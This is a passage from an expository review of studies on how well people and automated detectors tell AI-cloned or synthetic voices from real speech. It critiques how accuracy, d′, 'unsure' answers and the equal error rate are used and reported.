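Comparisons between types of system within the 2026 game are more reliable. The game mixed all types together, so players couldn't be more suspicious of one type than another before hearing the clip. The same false alarm rate of 35.9% applies throughout, and the third column uses it to turn each hit rate into a d′:

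| Type of system | Fakes called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models over audio codes | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow matching | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Attacks from ASVspoof 5 | 85.9% | 1.44 |

Müller and Choong point out that the stable average hides this spread. Players caught 65.4% of fakes from commercial services and audio-code language models, but 74.9% of those from what Müller and Choong call legacy architectures. This complicates the claim that listeners are no worse at hearing artifacts. They still hear the artifacts of older designs, but the systems a fraudster would probably choose leave fewer to hear.

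In 2026, accuracy rose with practice, from 67.0% in players' first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and levelled off after about 20. The gain was larger in 2021, when players who stayed for at least 20 rounds went from 67% in the first ten to about 80%, then stopped improving. Less practice can't fully explain the lower scores in 2026, because even experienced players did worse than those in 2021.

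It isn't clear that the 2026 players learned to hear fakes better. If about 65% of clips were fake, a player with a d′ of 0.92 could raise their accuracy from 68.7% to about 71% just by answering "fake" more often. Also, only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing at round 50, and they may have been better from the start.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows how to check for this, using images. Its course showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which could easily have taught them to answer "AI" more often, so the researchers calculated sensitivity and criterion before and after. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards "AI", so most of the improvement probably came from better discrimination. Müller and Choong's data would allow the same comparison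 of early and late rounds.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of players. People who rated themselves as IT experts had a median accuracy of 72%, against about 67% for everyone else. Because most of the clips were fake, experts could have scored higher either by being better at hearing fakes or by being more suspicious. Age and native language made little difference in 2026, although in 2021 native English speakers did slightly better and accuracy declined with age.

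### When 37.5% isn't below chance

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. Twenty-two Americans heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 simulated scam calls, half read by people and half by a commercial speech system. The callers claimed to be from a bank, a tax office, a lottery or a television show. The listeners answered correctly 132 times out of 352 (37.5%), which the paper reports as reliably worse than random guessing.

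Listeners could answer "AI-generated", "human" or "uncertain". The researchers counted every "uncertain" as wrong and then compared the share of correct answers with 50%, the score for guessing between two answers. A listener who answers "uncertain" a fifth of the time and guesses otherwise will be right only 40% of the time.

The paper doesn't give the number of uncertain answers, but its table of the most common answer to each clip and the total of 132 correct answers imply that there were between 41 and 70. Guessing would then have produced a score of about 40% to 44%, and listeners got 42% to 47% of their definite answers right. A result of 47% could easily be due to luck. A result of 42% would be significantly below chance if all the answers were independent, but they came from only 22 people judging the same few voices.

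Counting "unsure" as wrong can even make a capable listener look worse than chance. Take this invented example:

| | "Fake" | "Unsure" | "Real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fake clips | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 real clips | 25 | 20 | 55 |

The listener gets 95 of 200 clips right, or 47.5%, when "unsure" answers count as wrong. But the listener clearly hears some difference, having labeled 40 of the fake clips as fake and only 25 of the real ones. Accuracy among definite answers is 59%. This is the better figure to report, provided the number of "unsure" answers appears beside it, because a listener can raise it by answering "unsure" on every difficult clip.

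Another solution is to treat the three answers as a scale, with "unsure" in the middle. Counting only "fake" answers gives a hit rate of 40%, a false alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of 0.42. Counting "unsure" answers as well raises the hit rate to 60% and the false alarm rate to 45%, with a d′ of 0.38. The two estimates are close because they measure the same ability at a stricter and a looser cut-off. Finer scales provide more cut-offs, and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve measures sensitivity without assuming bell curves of equal width. Researchers can also require a definite answer and then ask how confident the listener is, as Ivory and colleagues did.

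Bhatti and colleagues calculated d′ and found that it was about zero. They also report a mild bias towards answering "human", but the "uncertain" answers could have caused this. If the hit and false alarm rates are shares of all the clips, "uncertain" answers lower both rates, just as "human" answers would.

A d′ of zero means that listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, which contradicts the claim that they did reliably worse than guessing. A person has to detect the difference to be consistently wrong. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins more than ten times and asked which was worth more, and he chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would be wrong ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so he must have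 known which set was worth more.

Listeners to scam calls have no reason to give wrong answers on purpose, but they can mislabel a difference they hear. Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study took hesitations and lively delivery as signs of a person, and smooth or flat delivery as signs of a machine. If a program hesitates more convincingly than a nervous volunteer reading a script, someone using those rules will be wrong more often than right. Their d′ would be negative, and they could do better than chance by reversing every answer. This result would mean that listeners could distinguish the synthetic speech but had the wrong idea of what it sounds like.

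### Sampling voices as well as listeners

All 16 clips came from just four voices. Two belonged to the speech system, which calls them Michael and Matt, and two to men whom the researchers had hired online. The results differ sharply between them:

| Voice | Clips | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Michael (synthetic) | 4 | "Human" for all four |
| Matt (synthetic) | 4 | "Human" for two, "AI" for two |
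| Speaker 1 (human) | 4 | "AI" for three, a tie for one |
| Speaker 2 (human) | 4 | "Human" for two, "AI" for two |

Matt and Speaker 2 came out even, so it was only because of Michael and Speaker 1 that listeners seemed to mistake real voices for fake and fake voices for real. Speaker 1 may simply read stiffly. The researchers had chosen Speakers 1 and 2 from a larger group partly because their recordings were clear, and several listeners thought clear, flawless audio was a sign of AI. With a different volunteer, the same 22 people might have scored above chance.

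Adding listeners wouldn't have solved this, because it would only have made the estimates for the same two men more precise. Suppose that the share of people who recognise a human voice as human varies from speaker to speaker, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In a study with two speakers, the choice of speakers alone adds a standard error of 15/√2, or about 11 points, to the average, whether there are 22 listeners or 22,000. With 40 speakers, that error falls to about 2.4 points. The same reasoning applies to synthetic voices, and to synthesis systems if the researchers want to draw conclusions about synthetic speech in general.

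Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 human voices, 40 synthetic voices and 50 listeners in each of two experiments. Their statistical model allowed for differences between recordings as well as between listeners, so the margins of error account for the possibility that other voices would have given different results. Ivory and colleagues reused the human voices and their clones, but divided them into two sets so that nobody heard both a speaker and that speaker's clone. All of the clones came from one company's software, so the results may not apply to other software. Müller and Choong's game included 138 synthesis systems, but one of its three sources of real speech had only a single reader.

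## What listener studies have found

Most listening experiments tell people in advance that some of the voices are fake, a warning that someone who receives a fake voicemail may not get. Other experiments never mention AI and ask whether two recordings come from the same person or how human a voice sounds. Clones from the same company can score well on one of these questions and badly on another.

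### Warned listeners: real or fake?

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people, 281 in English and 248 in Mandarin. In each language, the real clips came from one woman, and the fakes came from VITS trained on her recordings. About half of the participants judged whether each of 20 clips was real or fake. The rest heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a fake version of the same sentence, and had to pick the fake.

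Lavan and colleagues used two kinds of voice from ElevenLabs. Some were clones, each based on about four minutes of a real speaker's recordings. Others were invented voices, which the software creates for a chosen gender, age and accent without copying anyone. One experiment mixed real voices with invented ones, another mixed real voices with clones, and a third used all three kinds. Each experiment had 50 listeners, all native English speakers living in the UK.

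Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) also used ElevenLabs clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Their 220 speakers were Americans who recorded themselves through a web page, reading sentences aloud and answering open questions. In the real-or-AI test, 300 people judged 40 clips each.

The d′ values below follow from the two percentages beside them:

| Study and type of fake | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real | d′ |
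|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, VITS | 73% | 68% | 1.07 |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices only | 59% | 81% | 1.11 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds: invented voices | 61% | 72% | 0.86 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds: clones | 30% | 72% | 0.06 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 67% | 0.73 |

The 2023 result is mostly of historical interest, since VITS was already an older system when Mai and colleagues chose it. People still misreport it. For example, *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that audio fakes were already indistinguishable from real voices in 2023, but listeners judged single clips correctly 70% of the time.

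When listeners heard pairs, they found the fake 86% of the time. Some of the gain over single clips is expected because a pair provides two pieces of evidence. If a listener forms a separate impression of each clip and picks the one that seems more fake, the gap between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/√2), or about 78% for a d′ of 1.07. The rest of the gain may come from hearing the same words twice, which removes differences between sentences. Pooling may also have lowered the single-clip d′. An old voicemail from his daughter might help the father in the same way, but it is unlikely to contain the same sentence.

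In the table's two studies of ElevenLabs clones, Lavan and colleagues' listeners could hardly tell the clones from real voices, while Barrington and colleagues' listeners did moderately well. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or fake, and chosen recordings without hesitations. Barrington and colleagues left all of these in. Everyone in their study identified six recordings correctly. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained "um"s, mouth clicks and background noise. Lavan and colleagues' result therefore applies better to clean, read speech, such as an advertisement, than to an unscripted voicemail.

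Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real recordings in all three of their experiments, but listeners called 81% of them human when they were mixed with invented voices and only 62% when they were mixed with clones. Listeners still overestimated the share of human voices in the third experiment, calling about 60% of all the voices human when only a third were.

(One published figure from that experiment looks wrong. The paper gives an average d′ of 2.93 for invented voices. A neutral listener with that sensitivity would be right about 93% of the time, which doesn't fit with calling 39% of the invented voices human.)

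### Is "indistinguishable" a fair summary?

In their title, Lavan and colleagues say only that voice clones are realistic. Queen Mary University of London gave its press release about the paper a bolder headline, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. That headline covers all AI voices, although listeners recognised about 60% of the invented ones as AI.

The headline has better support for the clones. The paper calls them indistinguishable in its discussion, and its results would pass the kind of equivalence test described earlier. The average listener's d′ for clones was 0.10 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. Based on the spread between listeners, the 90% confidence intervals reach up to about 0.20 and 0.22, within the earlier margin of 55% accuracy (a d′ of 0.25). However, nobody chose that margin in advance, and these intervals leave out the variation between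 voices. The second d′ was also significantly above zero, so listeners probably heard a slight difference.

Before the researchers mentioned synthetic voices, the same listeners rated how dominant each voice sounded from 0 to 100. Clones averaged 49.4 and real voices 44.0 (p = 0.015). The listeners therefore heard a difference, on average, but didn't connect it with AI. Someone who knew what the difference meant could have used it to help identify the clones.

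*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering audio, images, text and video. Average accuracy for audio was 62.08%, the highest of the four, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 83% because the average is based on only eight results. A second analysis in the same paper, based on odds ratios, gave an accuracy of 45% for audio.

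Diel and colleagues conclude that detection overall was not significantly above chance. The interval for audio is so wide that the result is also compatible with listeners being right four times out of five. An average across old and new systems has limited meaning, since d′ ranges from about 0.1 to 1.1 within Lavan and colleagues' experiments alone.

### Does training help?

Training has helped listeners little so far. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their participants before the test. This raised scores by about 3.8 points on a scale that gives more credit for confident correct answers. The area under the ROC curve for single clips rose from 73.8% to 75.5%. Without feedback, people did no better on the last clip than on the first, and replaying a clip didn't help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that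 brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

Listeners may not know which cues to rely on. In Mai and colleagues' study, people mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether they were right or wrong about a clip. Barrington and colleagues found that their best performers paid attention to the pace of speech more often than others, while the worst relied heavily on breathing. These are self-reports, so they may not describe how people actually decided.

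### The same person?

A cloned voice can sound human but be a little too deep to pass for the person it imitates. Researchers test how well clones imitate a person by playing listeners two recordings and asking whether the speaker is the same.

Barrington and colleagues gave this task to another 304 people without telling them that some voices might be AI-generated. The median listener answered "same" every time when both recordings were real and came from the same speaker, 83% of the time when one was a clone of the speaker's voice, and 11% of the time when the recordings came from two similar-sounding people. The 80% figure mentioned earlier comes from the 83% result.

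Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger test, with 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and the clones came from a different company, Cartesia. Each pair started with a real recording, followed by one of these:

| Second recording | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Same person, another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same person, different recording | 69% |
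| Clone of the same person | 59% |
| Different person from the same demographic group | 26% |
| Clone of that different person | 27% |

Listeners thought the voice clone was a different person 41% of the time, the figure Tang and Groh emphasise, but they thought the same of a real recording of the right person 31% of the time. The clone's shortcomings therefore account for only about ten percentage points. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners who don't know them often mistake this variation for a different speaker.

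The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures of 83% and 59%. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners took a stranger's voice for the right person 26% of the time, a clone 59% of the time and a real recording 69% of the time. The clone's rate is about 77% of the way from the stranger's to the real recording's. The same calculation with Barrington and colleagues' medians gives 81%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different software, speakers and listeners, but most of the gap between the headline figures seems to come from how easily listeners matched the real recordings.

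In an identity test, listeners compare a cloned voice with one person's voice, while in a real-or-fake test they compare it with their idea of human speech in general. A fraudster posing as someone's daughter needs to pass both tests, but one posing as an invented bank employee only needs to sound human.

Clones may also lose part of what makes a speaker distinctive. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise 43 speakers from acoustic features. It identified the right speaker for 85% of real recordings, but a classifier trained and tested on clones of the same speakers was correct for only 53%. Someone who has heard a speaker for years might notice what is missing, but listeners in these studies mostly couldn't, because they didn't know the speakers. Even in Tang and Groh's study, which used public figures, about 78% of judgments came from trials in which the listener failed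 to name the first speaker.

### Do clones sound more human than humans?

Psychologists call it "hyperrealism" when people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and didn't find it. Voice clones scored 56.6 out of 100 for how real they sounded, compared with 57.6 for human voices. In the third experiment, the scores were 63.0 and 63.8. A few clones sounded more real than the people they copied, but that could easily be chance because there was only one short clip per voice.

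Zhou and colleagues reported in May 2026 that listeners rated cloned voices as significantly more humanlike than the originals. They recorded 86 people reading a standard passage, cloned their voices with three systems, including ElevenLabs, and had 177 Americans who spoke only English rate the originals and clones on a five-point scale. The listeners also rated the clones as warmer (2.8 against 2.4) and more authoritative, and said they would trust them more.

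None of the 86 speakers were native speakers of English, and the clones sounded much more like native speakers. Listeners who associate fluent, familiar speech with "humanlike" would rate such clones higher even if they never wondered which recordings were synthetic. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar. Lavan and colleagues' data also fit this explanation, since their UK listeners were more likely to call a voice human if its accent was British rather than American.

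The studies also asked different questions. Zhou and colleagues asked "Does the clip sound humanlike?" and deliberately left the question ambiguous. Listeners may give a low score to a nervous reader with a strong accent even if they have no doubt that the reader is a person. So the two results are compatible, and the evidence for hyperrealism in voices is still weak. A better test would clone native and non-native speakers with the same software and ask listeners directly which recordings are real.

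The setting may also affect how human a voice seems. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025) used synthetic voices for mindfulness exercises and found that listeners were more inclined to rate them as human when the voices were not labeled as AI. Its discussion suggests that a calm synthetic voice may seem more human in an exercise that calls for calm.

### Finding the fake part of a recording

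For *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), Erscoi and Kinnunen asked 47 Americans in December 2025 to act as social media moderators and mark anything in a recording that sounded artificial. The 20 clips all had some background noise. Five were real, five were fully synthetic, and ten were real recordings with synthetic passages spliced in.

The researchers also varied three things that might affect trust. Half of the listeners read that they were evaluating a promising new technology, and the other half read that an attacker was targeting the platform. Before each clip, people saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Half of the time, the researchers labeled the clip as coming from "a verified source", whether or not it was genuine.

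The paper's most dramatic result, that listeners as a group never correctly identified a fully synthetic clip, depends on the scoring rule. The researchers combined everyone's marks and classified a clip as fully synthetic only if the marks covered more than 70% of it. Clips with smaller coverage counted as partly synthetic, and all five fully synthetic clips ended up in that category. If the question had been whether a clip contained any synthetic speech, the group would have been right about all five of those clips and four of the five real ones.

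The rule is hard to satisfy because listeners could flag a single moment instead of selecting a whole passage. With a margin of 0.2 seconds on each side, a flag covers 0.4 seconds, or 4% of a ten-second clip. A listener who was sure the whole clip was fake and placed one flag to say so would have missed 96% of it.

In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, listeners marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the speech in real clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.41. That is poor but better than guessing. The paper also describes this detection as below chance because 8.3% is less than 50%, but 50% is the wrong comparison when listeners leave most of every recording unmarked. In the spliced clips, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic parts and 11.4% of the real parts, perhaps because a change of voice is easier to notice next to real speech.

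None of the trust cues had a significant effect on how much synthetic speech people found, but the study was too small to show that such cues don't matter. The estimated effect of removing the "verified source" label is a gain of 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +7. For the attack story, the interval runs from −11 to +8. An effect of 7 or 8 points would be large, since people found so little synthetic speech overall. Erscoi and Kinnunen acknowledge that telling everyone to look for fakes probably weakened the cues.

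### Listeners who don't expect a fake

Warning listeners about fakes makes them more willing to answer "fake" and probably makes them listen more carefully for flaws. Both changes increase the share of fakes they catch, so experiments with warned listeners will tend to overestimate how many fakes people notice by ear in daily life. These experiments will also overestimate how often people doubt real speech.

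People are less suspicious of everyday voicemails than of recordings in an experiment, and this alone can greatly reduce how many fakes they notice. Barrington and colleagues' listeners had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.73 and called a third of the real voices fake. They detected 61% of the fakes. If a listener with the same sensitivity doubted only 1% of genuine messages, he would notice about 5% of fakes. Even with a d′ of 2, he would notice only 37%.

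There is less direct evidence. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lovato and colleagues that asked people how likeable some videos were before asking whether the person in them was real. Participants were right 51% of the time, whereas viewers in another study who had been warned about fakes did clearly better than chance on videos from the same collection. This is at most weak evidence about voices, because the fakes altered faces.

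In one of their five experiments, Groh and colleagues presented real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden as text, audio or video and asked participants what came to mind, so that any suspicion had to come from the participants themselves. People still distinguished real from fabricated speeches better with audio or video than with text alone. Sun and colleagues cite work by Malinka and colleagues in which telling people in advance about possible audio fakes affected how well they recognised them.

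Experiments also leave out information that could protect people. The father knows where his daughter is supposed to be and whether she would ask for money, and he can call her back. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, which did warn participants, 501 people judged the presidents' speeches with 81% accuracy from audio alone. They knew both men's voices and politics, although their accuracy was only 57% from transcripts alone.

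### Age, language, length and phone lines

Older people are frequent targets of phone scams, but the evidence that they are worse at recognizing fake speech is mixed. Barrington and colleagues tested listeners aged 18 to 77 and found that age made almost no difference. Their confidence interval rules out a drop in accuracy of much more than one percentage point for every 12 years of age. However, older people who take paid online studies may be unusually comfortable with technology. Lavan and colleagues cite an experiment by Herrmann in which older adults were less sensitive to synthetic speech than younger ones. In the 2021 game by Müller and colleagues, accuracy fell with age.

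Mai and colleagues found no significant difference between English and Mandarin. Scores in Mandarin were 1.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 1 point lower to 4.5 points higher. But each language had only one speaker, so a difference between the two women could have hidden a difference between the languages.

Listeners seem to judge clips more accurately when the clips are much longer. Mai and colleagues used clips of 2 to 11 seconds and found that length had no significant effect on judgments of single clips. Barrington and colleagues used clips ranging from under a second to almost a minute, and accuracy rose with length. Unscripted speech was also easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 clips, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that contained both. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the follow-up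 couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This is sensible, but their listeners only heard recordings. The "unscripted" clones were also generated from transcripts of real speech, so they may have sounded suspiciously fluent if the transcription software left out the "um"s. A program that composes its own answers, or a fraudster using voice conversion, could sound quite different.

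None of these studies played the same clips with and without a phone line, so the effect of telephone quality is harder to estimate. The nearest evidence comes from Barrington and colleagues, who found no significant effect of background noise on accuracy, although listeners often mentioned the noise as a clue.

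## The equal error rate

In most listening experiments, people gave one answer per clip, so researchers could measure only one pair of rates for false alarms and missed fakes. A detector gives each clip a score, so researchers can count its mistakes at any threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the rate of missed fakes. Most papers on detectors report it as their main result.

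### Sliding the threshold

Suppose a detector scores ten genuine clips and ten fakes, with higher scores meaning "real":

- Genuine: 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10
- Fake: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5

Clips that score at or below the threshold get the verdict "fake".

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed fake rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0% | 50% |
| 3.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 4.2 | 20% | 20% |
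| 5.2 | 30% | 10% |
| 5.7 | 30% | 0% |

As the threshold rises, the false alarm rate climbs from 0% to 100% and the missed fake rate falls from 100% to 0%, so the two must cross. Here they cross at a threshold of 4.2, and the EER is 20%.

The two rates rarely match exactly on a real test set, because each changes in steps of one clip. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, average the two rates at the threshold where they are closest. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, interpolate instead. If the fake that scored 5.5 were missing from the example, the rates would be closest at a threshold of 3.8, where the detector misclassifies one of the ten genuine clips and one of the nine fakes. Removing that one clip would nearly halve the EER, to 10.6%, because the test is so small.

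### ROC and DET curves

A detector's ROC curve, like a listener's, plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine clips rejected. The EER is the error rate at the point where this curve crosses the diagonal from top left to bottom right. On that diagonal, the share of fakes missed equals the false alarm rate.

The curves of good detectors bunch together in the top left corner, where they are hard to compare. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve to spread them out. It plots the two error rates against each other, with both axes spaced by the z function from signal detection theory. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about three times as long as the step from 40% to 50%.

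If the scores of real and fake clips each follow a bell curve, the DET curve is a straight line. If the two bell curves are also equally wide, the line slopes at 45 degrees and the EER is Φ(−d′/2), so an EER of 20% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7.

### Why shifting the scores doesn't change the EER

Now suppose that a different phone line adds 3 to every score. The two error rates are still 20% each, but at a threshold of 7.2 instead of 4.2. Anyone who kept the old threshold would accept 70% of the fakes and reject no genuine speech, even though the EER has not changed.

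The same is true of any change to the scores that keeps the clips in the same order and leaves ties as ties. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that no such change can alter the EER. A threshold splits the ranked clips into two groups, and the error rates depend only on which clips are in each group. If the order stays the same, the same splits are possible, though the thresholds that produce them may change. The detector can therefore reach the same pairs of error rates as before, including the pair where the two rates are equal.

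Adding a constant to the scores, multiplying them by a positive number or converting them into probabilities preserves their order, so the EER doesn't change. If a developer claims to have lowered the EER in one of these ways, Zhou and Wang would suspect a programming error or leaked labels. They tried three order-preserving corrections on a collection of clips of public figures, and the EER stayed at 11.18% each time.

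The result applies only when every score goes through the same change. If a phone line raises the scores of some recordings in a test but not others, a fake can overtake a genuine clip, and the EER can change.

The EER depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so it also can't show whether the detector has stopped working properly. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports training one detector design 24 times. Four of the runs collapsed, giving nearly the same output for every clip. The collapsed runs had average EERs of 48% to 53%, which looked like ordinary poor performance, and one run that hadn't collapsed did even worse.

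### Why researchers use it

A program that calls everything fake can have high accuracy if most of the test clips are fake, but it can't have a low EER. Researchers calculate one of the EER's two error rates from the real clips and the other from the fakes, so adding more fakes of the same kind doesn't systematically raise or lower it. They also don't have to decide how common fakes will be in practice, or how much worse it is to miss a fake than to reject a real customer, to calculate the EER.

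A single number also makes it easy to follow a field over time. The early ASVspoof challenges used the EER as their main measure. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept it as a secondary measure in *ASVspoof 2019*, and Wang and colleagues still report it for ASVspoof 5 to provide some continuity. But EERs are directly comparable only when the detectors are tested on the same recordings. The recordings have changed between rounds, so a lower EER in a later round could mean better detectors or easier fakes.

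### What one crossing point leaves out

Researchers need to know which test clips are fake to find the EER threshold, but someone screening voicemails has to choose a threshold without knowing which ones are fake. *AUDDT* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing detectors on many collections, calls the EER over-optimistic because researchers pick a new threshold for each collection, while a product needs one that works on all of them. When Zhou and Wang applied a threshold from another collection to the one where the EER was about 11%, it rejected most of the genuine speech.

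The EER also describes performance at a setting few users would choose, where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. At an EER of 5%, a bank that receives a million genuine calls a month would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. If its staff can check only 1,000, the bank needs a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the EER is a poor guide to how many fakes the detector would catch at that rate.

Suppose two hypothetical detectors both have an EER of 5% and scores that follow bell curves. Detector A's scores are half as spread out for genuine clips as for fakes, while detector B's are twice as spread out, perhaps because it gives very low scores to noisy recordings of real people.

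| False alarm rate | Fakes missed by A | Fakes missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 89% |

At the bank's threshold, A catches 82% of fakes and B catches 11%. On a DET plot, the two detectors' error rates form straight lines with different slopes that cross at the EER. B does better on the other side of the crossing. If a user can tolerate missing only 1% of fakes, B wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips and A flags 39%. Martin and colleagues warned in 1997 that "a single performance number is inadequate" when two kinds of error trade off, and recommended showing the whole curve.

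Measuring performance at low false alarm rates takes a lot of genuine speech. In a test with 1,000 genuine clips, a false alarm rate of 0.1% is one clip, so the threshold depends entirely on the two or three genuine clips that the detector rates most likely to be fake.

### Pooled and average EERs

Most tests include fakes from several synthesis systems, and researchers combine the results in different ways. For a pooled EER, they put all the scores together and find one threshold. For an average EER, they find a separate threshold and EER for each system or collection and then take the mean of the EERs. *Speech DF Arena* (2025), which describes a public leaderboard for detectors, uses both.

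The number of clips from each system affects the pooled figure. Suppose a detector easily separates genuine speech from the output of system X (d′ = 4, EER 2%) but struggles with system Y (d′ = 1, EER 31%):

| Fakes in the test | Average EER | Pooled EER | Y's fakes missed at the pooled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from X, 100 from Y | 17% | 7% | 68% |
| 100 from X, 900 from Y | 17% | 29% | 32% |

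Both rows use the same detector and synthesis systems. In the first row, the pooled EER is a respectable 7%, even though two-thirds of Y's fakes get through. The average doesn't change with the number of clips, but it uses a different threshold for each system, which would require knowing in advance which program might have made the voicemail.

Kwok and colleagues found a real case of the same problem. With one set of genuine clips, the EER threshold was −3.78 against one group of fakes and 1.95 against another. When they combined the two groups, the threshold was −3.67, almost the same as for the first group alone.

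When a detector's scores differ in level between collections, no single threshold works well for all of them, and the pooled EER tends to be higher than the average EER across collections. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on seven combinations of data and tested each version on 14 collections. The pooled EER was higher than the average for all seven versions, by about 1.6 to 6 percentage points. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports a much smaller gap on the leaderboard's 14 collections. The version of its detector trained on more data had a pooled EER of 2.14% and an average of 1.79%.

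Both figures can hide a synthesis system that defeats the detector. Kwok and colleagues tested three detectors on 164 synthesis systems and nine kinds of genuine speech. The best detector had an average EER of about 8%, but against the hardest system for each kind of genuine speech, its EER ranged from 31% to 90%. (An EER above 50% means reversing the detector's scores would lower the error rate.) A fraudster can try several programs and keep the one that works, so the worst case may be more relevant than the average. Nautsch and colleagues found that a few attacks dominated the ASVspoof 2019 results, so they also gave worst-attack figures for selected entries.

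The EER also depends on the choice of genuine speech. Another of the three detectors had an average EER of 1% when the genuine clips were news sentences and 22% when they came from one set of interviews. Testing many synthesis systems against a single collection of clean, read speech would not reveal this difference.

### How uncertain is an EER?

The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has 138,688 genuine clips from 737 speakers, about 188 clips each. If a detector wrongly flags one clip from a speaker with an unusual voice or a bad microphone, it will probably flag others. If errors on two clips from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, the set gives about as much information on the false alarm rate as 7,000 independent clips. The 95% margin of error around a rate of 5% then grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. If the same number of clips came from just 20 speakers, they would give only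 as much information as 200 independent clips, and the margin would be 3 points.

Researchers can allow for this by resampling speakers instead of clips. They draw speakers at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, then recalculate the EER from all the clips of the speakers drawn. They repeat this about a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval for the EER. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) resamples 705 speakers this way to compare EERs, and also resamples individual examples and eight held-out parts of the data.

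The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has even fewer attacks than speakers, only 16. More clips from each attack don't make up for this, just as more listeners don't make up for having few voices. If the missed fake rate varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of attacks alone adds a standard error of 2.5 points. Even that calculation treats the 16 as a random sample of the attacks a detector will face, when in fact the organisers chose them and couldn't include systems that don't exist yet.

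Training adds another source of chance, because a detector's initial weights and the order of its training examples are partly random and are fixed by a number called the seed. Lysikova and colleagues compared a standard training method with seven variations, using three seeds for each. With one seed, a variation had an average EER of 30.7% across five collections, against 34.9% for the standard method, a 12% relative improvement that a paper based on a single run might have reported as progress. With another seed, the same variation scored 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. Its extra training penalty had so little weight that the variation was almost identical to the standard method, so nearly all of that difference came from the seed.

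These detectors were trained only briefly and had high error rates, which may have exaggerated the effect. But the error rates of better detectors also vary with the random seed. *Bridging the Spoof Gap* (2023) cites a baseline whose EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% across seeds.

Training a detector several times can also show that an improvement is real. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) gives results for four versions of a detector, each trained with six random seeds. Adding a layer that tracks patterns over time cut one version's mean EER from 7.78% to 6.19%, and the worst run with the layer (6.51%) was better than the best run without it (7.38%). The two versions with this layer averaged 6.19% and 6.23%, and their runs overlapped heavily, so there is no good reason to prefer either one.

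### When the EER is justified

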